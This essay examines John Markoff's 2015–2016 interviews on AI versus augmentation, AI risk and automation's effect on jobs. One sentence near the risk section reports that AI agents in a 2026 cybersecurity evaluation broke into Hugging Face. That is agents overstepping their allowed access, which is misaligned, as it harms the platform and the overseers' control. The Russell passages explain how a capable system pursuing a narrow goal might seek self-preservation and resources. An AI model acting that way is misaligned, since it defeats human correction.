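# John Markoff's interviews and talks on AI, robots and augmentation, 2015–2016

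## The talks and the distinction they explained

John Markoff is an American journalist who has written about Silicon Valley since 1977. He grew up in Palo Alto, took a master's degree in sociology, and worked for the computer magazines InfoWorld and Byte and for the San Francisco Examiner before joining the New York Times in March 1988, according to the career summary in Synced's *Interview with John Markoff*. He spent most of those years covering personal computers, the internet and computer security. He told the editor Hallie Siegel in Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016) that he moved to artificial intelligence and robotics partly out of boredom, because he felt he had written the same security story too many times. In 2013 he shared a Pulitzer Prize with a team of Times reporters for a series that dealt largely with Apple's manufacturing in China. Markoff's own article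 was about robots and the future of factories. He told the psychologist David Van Nuys in *The Social and Psychological Impact of AI and Robotics*, an episode of the podcast Shrink Rap Radio, that he had wanted to report it from China but went to Europe because he could not get a visa.

Markoff's book *Machines of Loving Grace: The Quest for Common Ground Between Humans and Robots* came out on 25 August 2015, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Machines of Loving Grace*. It is a history of the people who built AI and personal computing, and of what they thought their machines were for. The title comes from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". In *Rise of the Robots*, an interview for his old college, Whitman, Markoff said he liked its "note of irony". He had picked a more esoteric title, but his editor overruled him. He told PBS News Hour that he might have added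 a question mark to the title, since he thought society could go down either path and would probably go down both.

Markoff told Synced that he had finished writing the book at the end of 2013. He kept reading and reporting, and by the time he was promoting the book he had changed his mind about automation and employment. He told Whitman College that his view had moved further since he finished it. Readers therefore need the interviews as well as the book to know what he thought in 2015 and 2016.

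### Two laboratories near Stanford

Markoff repeatedly explained his subject with a story about two laboratories. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, came to Stanford in 1962 and set up the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He thought it would take about ten years to build a machine that could do everything a person can. The engineer Douglas Engelbart set up the Augmentation Research Center on the other side of the campus, at the research institute SRI, because he wanted computers to make small groups of people better at intellectual work. He invented the mouse and pioneered hypertext, the linking of documents that later led to the World Wide Web.

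Markoff traced two traditions to the two laboratories. He described artificial intelligence (AI) as building machines that do what people do and so can replace them, and intelligence augmentation (IA) as using computers to extend what people can do. The two differ in purpose, not technique, so he could count Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as augmentation even though it runs on AI methods. The distinction also does not depend on whether a machine has a body. He used "robot" very broadly, for software as well as machines that walk around, as he explained in WJCT's *How Close Are We Really To A Robot-Run Society?*, a written version of his interview with Terry Gross on the public radio programme Fresh Air.

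The disagreement predates both laboratories. Markoff told Robohub about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who published *Cybernetics*, a theory of control and communication, in 1948. Wiener came to believe that engineers might one day design people out of the future. He wrote a second book about the choice this presented, and sent letters to American union leaders warning them that software-controlled machines could destroy many of their members' jobs. McCarthy disliked Wiener and thought cybernetics focused too much on analogue machines. Markoff said that McCarthy, by his own account, chose the name "artificial intelligence" to set his ideas apart from Wiener's.

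Markoff told Synced how Engelbart had influenced the computers people now use. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto borrowed Engelbart's ideas for the Alto, an early personal computer, and Apple and Microsoft then commercialised them. According to Markoff, even the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, began as a way to use Engelbart's software remotely.

The next part of the story is the hardest to check. Markoff said that two research communities grew out of the laboratories, the AI community and the one that came to call its field human-computer interaction. He told Gross, in the Fresh Air extract in Zeringue's *John Markoff* (2015), that they had worked largely in isolation for 40 or 50 years and that it might be time for them to converge. He told PBS News Hour that they "basically don't talk to each other".

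He offered no measure of this, such as how often researchers on one side cite the other, and some of his own examples count against a strict reading. Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer, gave up on the field in the 1980s and moved to human-computer interaction. Markoff also told Robohub that about half of the AI field, as estimated from his reporting, wanted to use AI techniques in ways that kept people involved in the system's decisions. If half the field holds Engelbart's view, its members have at least heard of him. The claim is more credible as a reporter's impression of two professional cultures than as a finding about how much they communicate.

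Markoff told Van Nuys that he had planned the book around two people, one for each tradition, but one of them refused to cooperate when the project was well advanced. He then gathered many more designers whose decisions illustrated the contrast, and was particularly interested in those who had crossed from AI to augmentation. Because he chose these cases to illustrate the contrast, they make it vivid, but readers can't tell from them how many designers fit it.

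### The surgeon's robot and the paradox

The clearest example of augmentation came up by accident. Markoff had been making fun of a forecast that machines would take over manicures, and said he would not be the first to try one. Van Nuys objected that surgeons were already using robots inside people's bodies. Markoff answered that those robots are teleoperated, with a surgeon controlling every movement. He had visited Intuitive Surgical, which makes them, and had seen its next generation of machines. He was impressed by the vision system, which let surgeons see inside the body in ways they never could before. He said the company had concentrated "not on automation, but on augmentation", and that in principle the surgeon could operate less invasively.

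A robot in an operating theatre could therefore belong to either tradition, depending on who makes the decisions. Markoff gave no figures on patients' recovery or hospital staffing, so the example clarifies his definition but doesn't show that augmentation produces better results.

He also conceded a fundamental difficulty with the distinction, which is that augmenting people can displace them. He was most direct with Synced, saying that if you augment a person's power, "you also need fewer humans". To Van Nuys, he said only that augmentation could "potentially" displace people. The cautious version is right, because the effect depends on how much work there is. If better software doubles each employee's output, an office needs half as many employees to do the same amount of work, but it needs as many as before if lower prices bring in twice as many orders.

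The surgical robot shows another way a tool can augment people without threatening their jobs. Markoff praised it for better sight and smaller wounds, which improve each operation without necessarily letting one surgeon perform more of them. An augmenting tool threatens employment much less when it raises the quality of each person's work than when it raises the amount.

Self-driving cars were a harder case for Markoff. He told Synced that completely self-driving cars would mean fewer cars and less parking, and would let planners redesign whole cities, but would also put millions of people out of work. He called this a puzzle and did not claim to have solved it. He distinguished machines by what their designers intend, but a designer who sincerely wants to help workers may still leave fewer of them employed. Markoff often said that the outcome was a matter of human design, but this leaves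 out the employer, who decides what to do with the time saved.

### The appearances and their records

Markoff's talks started before his book was out. CITRIS's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015) announced a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, for 7 May, and the website Edge released a recorded conversation, Markoff's *The Next Wave* (2015), on 16 July. Robohub's *A conversation with Jerry Kaplan, Martin Ford and John Markoff* describes an evening, also before publication, when he appeared with two people who had written books on automation.

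Markoff's busiest stretch came around the publication of his book. Computer History Museum's *Machines of Loving Grace Author John Markoff in Conversation* (2015) dates his evening with John Hollar, the museum's chief executive, to 27 August. The next day the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted a podcast, Markoff, Chokshi and Copeland's *Talking Humans and Machines with NYT's John Markoff* (2015). On 29 September he spoke at The Interval, the San Francisco venue of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. The foundation's video of the talk is Markoff's *The Quest for Common Ground Between Humans and Robots* (2015). The Long Now Foundation (2015) had named the forecaster Paul Saffo as his interviewer.

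Several other dates have to be inferred. Zeringue posted the Fresh Air extract on 23 August 2015, so the programme had aired by then. Van Nuys invited Markoff onto Shrink Rap Radio after hearing it, so that interview came later. Bishop, who interviewed Markoff at Seattle's Town Hall for the technology site GeekWire, gave no date for the event. Markoff mentioned a research programme there that Toyota announced in September 2015, and Hamacher (2015), in *Q&A*, reposted the interview on 5 November, so the event took place between the announcement and the repost.

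Synced published its English version of the interview on 2 January 2017, but the conversation probably took place in late 2015. Markoff said in it that he had finished the book at the end of 2013, almost two years earlier.

His conversation with Tom Gruber, who helped design Siri, is harder to date and may not be from 2015 or 2016. TEDxBeaconStreet posted the video without a date, next to a biography in which Markoff "now writes for the science section", which he did from 2010 through 2015, according to TechfestNW's *John Markoff*. Gruber's biography on the same page credits him with more than eight years at Apple, which bought Siri in 2010, so that biography dates from about 2018.

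Markoff does not appear in the episode lists of EconTalk (2015) and EconTalk (2016), the economist Russ Roberts's weekly podcast, from 27 July 2015 to 12 September 2016, though it would have been a good place to press him on jobs. Roberts discussed robots with David Mindell of MIT instead.

| Date | Occasion and interviewer | Format | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2015 | Berkeley | Lecture | Event notice from CITRIS; a live webcast was planned |
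| 16 July 2015 | Edge | Recorded conversation | 38 minutes of audio (Markoff) |
| By 23 August 2015 | Fresh Air, Terry Gross | Radio interview | Transcript extract (Zeringue); written highlights (WJCT) |
| 27 August 2015 | Computer History Museum, John Hollar | Public conversation | Event notice and video (Computer History Museum) |
| 28 August 2015 (posted) | a16z, Sonal Chokshi and Michael Copeland | Podcast | Audio and a short summary (Markoff and colleagues) |
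| 4 September 2015 | PBS NewsHour, Jeffrey Brown | Television interview | Video and lightly edited transcript (PBS News Hour) |
| 29 September 2015 | The Interval, Paul Saffo | Public conversation | Video (Markoff) |
| September to early November 2015 | Seattle Town Hall, Todd Bishop | Public conversation | Audio and edited transcript (Bishop) |
| Undated, after Fresh Air | Shrink Rap Radio, David Van Nuys | Podcast | Full transcript (Van Nuys) |
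| Autumn 2015 | Whitman College, Janet Davis | Magazine interview | Edited text (Whitman College) |
| 28 January 2016 | Robohub, Hallie Siegel | Written interview | Text edited for length and clarity (Robohub) |
| Undated | TEDxBeaconStreet, with Tom Gruber | Public conversation | Video (TEDxBeaconStreet) |
| 2 January 2017 (English version) | Synced | Interview | Edited text, first published in Chinese (Synced) |

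These records vary in how well they show what Markoff thought. A full transcript includes his responses to objections. When he suggested to Van Nuys that shops without checkout staff might employ more people to help customers, Van Nuys replied that he didn't see that at Costco. "Exactly," said Markoff, adding that Amazon was no different. He had conceded most of the point, in an exchange that an editor short of space could easily have cut.

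Edited interviews, such as Synced's, need more careful reading. Midway through the article, a prose summary of Markoff's views calls the self-driving car a good model of augmentation. In the questions and answers that follow, he names Siri as the model and uses the car as his example of the paradox. On Fresh Air he had offered the self-driving car as an example of AI. Synced also quotes him as saying that he and Kaplan had come to feel that the threat of automation "is catastrophic", but a "not" is probably missing, because he says immediately afterwards that automation will not destroy all jobs anytime soon.

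An event notice shows only what subject was announced, and its wording is often not the speaker's. CITRIS promised a "sweeping history of the complicated and evolving relationship between humans and computers". That phrase is publicity copy, and it also appears in WNYC's *The Once and Future Robot Helper* (2015), for a radio interview on 1 September, in CSPO's *The Future of Robots & Humans* (2015), for a discussion on 16 November, and in CASBS's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a Stanford research centre's page about the book. According to the CITRIS notice, Markoff also argued that developers must draw a "bright line" between human and machine, but he did not make that demand to PBS News Hour, Van Nuys, Robohub or Synced.

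The number of appearances can also mislead, because some repeat the same material. MPR News' *Robots* (2015), which Minnesota listeners heard in October 2015, repeated the museum conversation. Even separate interviews often rest on the same reporting. Markoff said both in Seattle and on Shrink Rap Radio that Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot in China, had 20 million users and that a quarter of them had typed "I love you" to it. Both times he was repeating a single source, an article he had written with a colleague for the Times.

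## AI risk: his evidence from past forecasts and robot trials

By the summer of 2015, three prominent men had warned the public about AI. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, guessed that it was "our biggest existential threat". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he did not understand why some people were not concerned. Markoff's Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (2015) opened with all three remarks, and his interviewers kept returning to them.

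"I simply don't see it," Markoff said on Edge. At Seattle Town Hall, Bishop asked him whether machines would one day become sentient, self-aware beings with human emotions. Markoff asked for a timeframe, and Bishop suggested 2045. Markoff put the chance at zero, then "Absolutely zero". That is the year the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity, the supposed moment when computers overtake human intelligence.

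That forecast still has almost two decades to run, and it may be hard to score even then, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. It can't be right to take the zero literally. Under Bayes's rule, a person revises a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects the new evidence, so no discovery could change the mind of someone who starts at zero. Markoff was talking on a stage and presumably meant "very unlikely". On Edge he made a looser prediction, that 2045 would look more like 2015 than people think. That prediction is easier to prove wrong because it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of consciousness.

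He based these answers on the field's failed forecasts, on machines he had seen at work, and on the price of transistors.

### Forecasts that failed

Markoff told Bishop that he looked at AI from a sociologist's perspective, and that the field had promised too much since it began. McCarthy and his colleagues treated it as a summer project when they launched it in 1956. The Perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units), followed in 1958, and its backers expected thinking machines within a year. In 1963, when McCarthy asked the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, to fund his Stanford laboratory, he thought a thinking machine would take ten years.

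The 1956 example is weaker than the later two, because McCarthy and his co-organisers promised only a "significant advance" on some of the problems in their proposal for that summer's workshop, not a thinking machine. Markoff also told Robohub about the British mathematician James Lighthill, who examined AI researchers' claims in the early 1970s. The government then cut off the researchers' funding.

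In 2009 Markoff himself wrote a Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", about a meeting that the AI researcher Eric Horvitz had called to discuss whether AI threatened humanity. The researchers decided that it was not an immediate worry. Markoff told Robohub that he had only been the messenger.

This evidence justifies distrusting an enthusiast's date, but it does little to show that the goal is far away. Every forecast that something will happen by a certain year fails until the thing happens, so the record of failure looks worst just before the event. For example, anyone who predicted that Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers from the 1630s, would be fully proved by August 1994 was wrong, but Andrew Wiles completed his proof the next month.

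The Perceptron is a further problem for Markoff because he described deep learning on Edge as a modern version of the neural networks of the 1950s. Deep learning is the technique behind the recent advances in machine vision and speech, so the enthusiasts of 1958 had backed a method that worked, though they were wrong about the timing by about half a century. Markoff told Robohub that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, was an outcast early in his career because of Lighthill's report.

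Sceptical forecasts have also been wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave an example in a 2015 essay for Edge. The physicist Ernest Rutherford said confidently that nobody would ever find a feasible way to extract atomic energy, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and Markoff both chose their examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how often experts err in each direction.

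Markoff also liked a joke about a man who climbs a tree and reports steady progress toward the moon. He credited it to "Herbert" Dreyfus when he spoke to Van Nuys and to Douglas Hofstadter when he spoke to Robohub. It comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who made the comparison in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, when Hofstadter was still a student.

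The joke adds to the list of dates by explaining how a method can improve steadily and still never reach its goal. But readers still need a separate reason to believe that the method has a limit. Markoff thought he had found such a reason in 2015, at a fairground in California and in a laboratory in Seattle.

### The robots at Pomona

DARPA set up its Robotics Challenge after the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where workers had to flee before completely shutting down the plant. The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs.

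Markoff told Edge that only three of the 25 teams' machines completed the tasks. Most of the robots failed at the door, he said, and he repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's advice to anyone worried about the Terminator to "just keep your door closed". The winner took about 45 minutes to do work that Markoff thought a person could do in about five.

Markoff's main figures hold up, with some corrections. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015), the Defense Department's account, lists 23 teams. Three did score all eight points. The winning time was 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How KAIST DRC-HUBO Won DARPA Robotics Challenge*. The five minutes is only Markoff's estimate, and in his preview of the event he had written "less than 10". His report from the fairground, *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (2015), describes robots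 collapsing through doorways, but also falling off stairs and keeling over as they reached for a valve. It gives no count of the robots that failed at the door.

People were steering the robots, though a listener could easily miss this. Markoff had written in the preview that none of the robots would be autonomous, and Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, told him that without a person "these machines could hardly do anything at all". The operators sat in a garage area about a quarter of a mile away. DARPA deliberately degraded their wireless links to imitate a disaster, and the robots often stood motionless for minutes until the connection improved. These delays caused some of the slowness that Pratt compared to watching a golf match.

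The strongest team from the earlier trials was also missing. Schaft, a Japanese company that Google had bought, completed every task it tried in Florida in December 2013, and Google then withdrew it. Markoff told Robohub that the falling robots were "the state of the art", which slightly understates what the best robots could do.

The contest was good evidence that in 2015 nobody could build a machine that would walk into a wrecked building and do a rescuer's work unaided, so people who feared an army of Terminators could indeed relax. It was much weaker evidence about whether machines could think. Markoff wrote in his own preview that researchers had noticed for decades that the simplest tasks for people, such as getting a coin out of a pocket, were the hardest for machines. If that is so, a robot's trouble with a door handle is little evidence of how well a computer without hands might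 reason.

The evidence from the robot trials also captured only one moment in the technology's development. Markoff recalled in the same article that no entrant in DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, covered more than seven miles of a 150-mile course. A year later a Stanford team won the $2 million prize. *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge*, a blog post from after the Pomona finals, argued that a popular video of the falls hid how far the robots had come since the 2013 trials. The robots had worn tethers to hold them up at those trials but ran without ropes or power cords at Pomona, so some of the falls happened because the test was harder.

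### An exam in geometry

Markoff's Seattle example came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers he found "much more grounded" than the rest of the field. They and colleagues at the University of Washington had built GeoS, a program that answers geometry questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. It uses computer vision to interpret diagrams, language processing to read the text, and a geometric solver to find the answer. GeoS got 49 per cent of official questions right, about the level of an average 11th grader, according to the University of Washington's *AI system solves SAT geometry questions as well as average human test-taker* (2015). The researchers calculated that the same performance across the whole mathematics test would score roughly 500 out of 800.

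Eck pointed out in *Robots Are Now Smart Enough to Take the SAT* that the program had not seen the questions before. Markoff wrote about the program for the Times and told Van Nuys that his article was in that day's paper, which dates their conversation to about 21 September 2015.

He was more struck by what such programs could not do. He told Bishop that even in tests for fourth and fifth graders, 40 or 50 per cent of the questions include an image, and that the institute's staff had shown him how badly their software recognised arrows. Eck also reported that the most sophisticated programs struggled with what an arrow means in a diagram.

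Markoff concluded from the robots and the exam that perception was advancing but cognition was not. He told Bishop that computers were starting to see, speak and listen, but "they are not beginning to think". On Edge he said there had been no breakthroughs "in planning and thinking". Pratt, who ran the Robotics Challenge, had drawn the same contrast in Markoff's preview of the contest.

GeoS doesn't fit the contrast well. The solver could do geometry, which is a limited kind of reasoning, while its trouble with arrows came from reading a picture. Markoff might have answered that a program has to think to understand what an arrow is doing in a particular diagram, and he described the problem to Van Nuys in roughly those terms. But if reading a diagram takes thought, perception and cognition overlap, and it is hard to say that one is advancing quickly while the other isn't advancing at all.

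The 2015 claim about cognition is now out of date. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A system that can contribute to such a proof is reasoning by any useful standard.

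The proof removes one of the main reasons Markoff gave for the 2045 forecast, though the forecast could still be right. It is not evidence either way about whether the system is conscious.

### The price of a transistor

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades each transistor also became cheaper, and much of the confidence that thinking machines were near came from projecting that trend forward. Markoff said on Edge that he had "suddenly discovered it was over". The price of each transistor had stopped falling in the previous two years. He immediately corrected himself, saying that the trend might only have paused, and mentioned Kurzweil's answer that some other technology will take over when silicon reaches its limit. He returned to the subject in August on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, where the summary by Markoff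 and colleagues includes the phrase "the wheels finally falling off of Moore's Law".

If he was right about the price, he had removed one argument for expecting thinking machines soon. That is not the same as having an argument that they are distant, and transistor prices are only part of what determines how much computing an AI developer can use:

computation = money spent × computations per dollar

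If prices don't change, a company that spends a hundred times as much gets a hundred times the computation. Computation per dollar can also rise while transistors cost the same, because engineers can arrange them to do more of the arithmetic that neural networks need. Better algorithms get more out of each computation. Over the next decade, AI developers spent more, designed chips this way and improved their algorithms.

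Spending can't grow forever, and a stalled transistor price could matter more when that growth stops. So far the stall has not produced the plateau that Markoff expected.

### Danger without consciousness

Markoff usually answered the warnings by talking about self-aware machines. Russell thought this was the wrong subject and had said so before Markoff's book came out.

The occasion was a debate on Edge about *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of AI a distraction. Lanier imagined cheap drones that kill people, and argued that it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm control them, since the drones do the damage either way. Markoff arrived as Lanier was leaving the conversation that became the essay, and told Edge's editor to read his own forthcoming article on weapons that choose their own targets.

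Russell replied to Lanier that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". People give a machine a goal, and it looks for the actions that best achieve it. If the goal mentions only some of the things those actions affect, the machine may push the others to extremes whenever that helps, and people may care a great deal about one of them. For example, a delivery system whose only goal is short journey times may not slow down near a school.

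In his 2015 essay for Edge, Russell used the well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which starts turning all the matter it can reach into them. He had also argued in the debate that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it finish whatever job it has.

Markoff told Van Nuys that it was not clear to him why machines smarter than people would decide to destroy them. He thought they would more likely get bored and go off to do something more interesting, like the software in the film *Her*. On Russell's account, the machine needs neither hostility nor a decision to destroy anybody, because the harm is a side effect of doing its job well.

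Markoff was not the only sceptic to leave this point unanswered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, complained in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Brooks and the philosopher John Searle had scarcely touched the ideas of Russell or of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. In *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Krakovna (2015) reported on 1 June that Russell had lectured in Cambridge on common misconceptions about AI risk. Markoff named Russell and Bostrom to Robohub among those who foresaw an exponential increase in what machines could do, but answered that many computer scientists thought the possibility of "self-aware thinking machines" vastly overstated.

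Part of Markoff's argument holds despite Russell's objection. A machine has to be competent before a badly chosen goal makes it dangerous on a large scale, and Markoff was right that the machines of 2015 were not. But his case then depends entirely on how soon machines would become competent, and his premises about that are much less convincing now. Russell acknowledged uncertainty too, writing that nobody yet understood to what extent better decision-making might magnify small errors in a machine's goals. He was hopeful that machines could learn what people value by observing what they do.

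### Gene editing, autonomy and regulation

Markoff did think that some technologies threatened humanity's survival. Asked about films, he gave Bishop what he called his "glib answer", that if he had to pick an existential threat it would be genetic engineering. He named CRISPR/Cas9, a tool for editing DNA, and gene drives, which make an altered gene spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would. He worried that such tools would make it easy to edit the germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children. He did not explain how this would endanger the species, or compare the likelihood of this threat with that of AI. Even if he was right to rank genetic engineering as the worse danger, AI could still be a serious one.

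Markoff was more sympathetic to people warning about AI than his headlines suggest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, or others on its behalf, had complained about press coverage full of Terminators. Markoff told Robohub that the Institute had partly brought this on itself by talking about "existential risks", since the Terminator is one. But he supported its efforts and Musk's because machines were gaining autonomy "in everything from the workplace to weapons". He thought this was worth discussing whether or not the machines were self-aware.

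Markoff's most durable point about risk was that autonomous machines, which make decisions without a person approving each one, had begun to arrive, while machines that think as humans do had not. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

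In an August 2016 interview, *Machines of Loving Grace. Interview with John Markoff*, Zicari (2016) asked him about Musk's suggestion that governments might need to regulate AI. Markoff said he shared the concerns of Musk and others but not their belief in an imminent singularity. He said autonomy raised "specific ethical and safety concerns" and called regulation "an obvious response". In his view, governments could and should regulate AI, like any other technology, when human safety was at stake.

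That answer is compatible with "I simply don't see it", though it sounds warmer. In 2015 he was rejecting a prediction about self-aware machines, and in 2016 he was talking about autonomous ones. His rule is easy to apply to a car but harder to apply to a general-purpose system still in the laboratory, because nobody yet knows what people will use it for. Markoff did not say who should test such a system or when. Russell, though worried about AI, had written in the 2014 debate that regulating basic research seemed infeasible and misdirected, and he wanted researchers to change what they were trying to build.

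## Jobs: his evidence from economists, ageing populations and particular trades

Markoff had once worried far more about jobs than about self-aware machines. "I had my hair on fire for a long time," he said in Seattle. In 2010 he began reporting on e-discovery software, which searches the electronic documents that opposing sides in a lawsuit must exchange. He told Bishop that the software read documents demonstrably better than people and was displacing paralegals who cost $35 an hour and lawyers who cost $400. In a Dutch factory he had watched 128 robot arms assemble electric shavers, so fast that the company kept them in glass cabinets to protect the supervisors, according to Synced.

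Markoff credited much of his change of mind to Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel prize in economics. On Edge, he recalled a dinner a couple of years earlier where he was "ranting" about the automation of Chinese factories. Kahneman told him he didn't get it and said, "In China, the robots are going to come just in time."

### An ageing workforce

Kahneman meant that China would soon be short of workers. Demographers measure the problem with the dependency ratio, the number of people too old or too young to work relative to those of working age:

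dependency ratio = (children + older people) ÷ people of working age

When a large generation retires and a smaller one replaces it, the ratio rises, and fewer workers have to produce what everybody consumes. In that situation, a robot that takes over a retired person's job puts nobody out of work.

Markoff told Bishop that Japan would lose a third of its population over the next 30 or 40 years, and that Europe was spending a billion dollars on robots to care for the old. He said that by 2020 the world would have more people over 65 than under five for the first time in history. He was right about the direction of these trends. China's working-age population had already begun to shrink in 2012, and the United Nations later dated the global crossover to 2018. Japan's official projection had the country losing a third of its population by about 2060, a little later than he said.

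The crossover is poor evidence for Kahneman's argument because it compares two groups of dependants and leaves out workers. A fall in births even lowers the dependency ratio for about 15 years, until the children who were not born would have started work.

How much ageing helps also depends on how fast machines replace workers. Losing a third of a population over 40 years is about 1 per cent a year, so robots that replaced 1 per cent of Japan's workers each year would roughly fill the gap. If machines replaced people several times faster, most of the displaced workers would still need other jobs. The vacancies may also not suit them, since a shortage of carers for the elderly is little help to an assembly worker who can't do that work or lives too far away.

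### Forecasts of boom and collapse

Markoff read as much of the economics as he could and told Bishop he had concluded that "nobody has a clue". He described two extremes. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, argued that the biggest job renaissance in history was about to begin, while Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, argued that all human jobs would be obsolete by 2045.

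He gave Van Nuys a different version of Vardi's view, a forecast that computers or robots would be able to do virtually any human task by 2045. This is a weaker claim, because people may go on doing a job that a machine could do if the machine costs too much or customers prefer a person.

The same distinction matters for the Oxford study behind the manicure forecast that Markoff had mocked. He told Van Nuys that it put about 40 per cent of all jobs at risk within 20 years or so, and gave manicurists and pedicurists a 98 per cent chance of elimination. The study, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, in fact put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to score all 702 occupations in their data.

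The absurd score for manicurists is a good reason to distrust Frey and Osborne's model, but Markoff was partly attacking a prediction they hadn't made. They were estimating what machines would be technically able to do, and they wrote that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

His favourite example was the barista. He told Bishop that a machine could probably make a latte as well as a person, and asked the Seattle audience how many of them would go to a Starbucks without people. Several raised their hands. Markoff replied that a smaller fraction of the population would, because customers go to Starbucks for the human contact.

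That is plausible for a café, where customers may care who serves them, but Markoff's other examples were jobs without that protection. He had a video of a robot doing work like unloading lorries. He said people moved a box about every six seconds, while the robot's makers had got it down to four and thought they could reach two. He had also visited a grocery warehouse where one half needed many workers and the other half had none. He expected machines to take over telephone work such as sales and technical support early on, since they would soon do it reasonably well.

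### Lawyers, bank tellers and Kodak

Markoff had a better argument against the Oxford total from law, the trade that had first alarmed him. He told Synced about a study that divided a lawyer's work into about 12 activities, including counselling clients, going to trial and convincing juries. AI had affected only one, reading documents. He called this task automation, in which a machine takes over part of a job rather than all of it. Journalism was similar, because software could write some stories but could not yet do interviews.

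Synced credits the study to "MIT labor economists" and names Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in brackets, which is probably an error. The description fits *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2015), by Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, a labour economist at MIT. Remus and Levy estimated that if law firms adopted all the new technology at once, lawyers' hours would fall by about 13 per cent.

Counting tasks can still mislead, since one activity out of 12 may take much more or less than a twelfth of the working day. The share also varies between workers. Software that reads documents automates a small part of the job for a partner who argues in court, but nearly the whole job for a paralegal who reads documents all day. Markoff's two accounts of e-discovery are therefore compatible, and the people he worried about in 2010 may have been right to worry.

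In a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn applied the same reasoning to whole countries. They looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, instead of giving everyone in an occupation the same score, and put only 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk. Much of the difference between 47 and 9 per cent comes from this choice of method.

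Markoff cited bank tellers as an example of a job that had survived after machines took over one of its central tasks. He told Van Nuys that President Obama had been wrong in 2011 to blame cash machines for a fall in the number of tellers. He said the number had stayed flat because cheap computing and telecommunications had let banks open branches everywhere.

The economist James Bessen had worked out the figures. Between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent. Multiplying the two changes gives:

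(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

Each branch needed only 65 per cent as many tellers as before, but the number of branches grew, so banks still needed about 93 per cent as many across those branches.

This depended on banks wanting more branches, and the number of tellers fell during the 2010s as customers began to bank on their phones. Markoff also conceded that counting tellers left out the clerks who used to move cheques around in the back office, where he said it was "like a neutron bomb has gone off".

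Bessen told Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk in May 2016 that workers often wait years before an innovation raises their wages, according to the episode summary in Play Podcasts' *EconTalk*. Markoff was not a guest in the last months of 2016 either, according to the programme's feed, Roberts's *EconTalk*.

Markoff's last case was a comparison that several authors had used to alarm readers. Kodak, the film company, had employed 140,000 people and gone bankrupt, while Instagram had only 13 programmers when it became a success. On Edge, Markoff said that Kodak had caused its own failure through strategic blunders, and that its competitor Fuji had come through the same change very well. He was right that Instagram wasn't to blame. Instagram started in October 2010, and when Kodak filed for bankruptcy 15 months later it had fewer than 20,000 employees, so most of the jobs had gone before Instagram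 existed.

However, Fuji's survival doesn't show that those jobs could have survived, because the company survived by moving into other products, such as medical equipment and cosmetics. Markoff also argued that Instagram depended on the modern internet, which had probably created between 2.5 and 5 million jobs. He gave no source for the range, and he didn't subtract the jobs the internet eliminated at newspapers, record shops and travel agencies, as a fair total would.

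### Jobs and work

Markoff had a general theory behind these cases. He told Bishop that he had started as a Marxist and come round to the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who, in Markoff's paraphrase, held that technology destroys jobs but not work. Economists call the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out the "lump of labour" fallacy. When machines make goods cheaper, people have money left over to spend on other things, which somebody has to produce.

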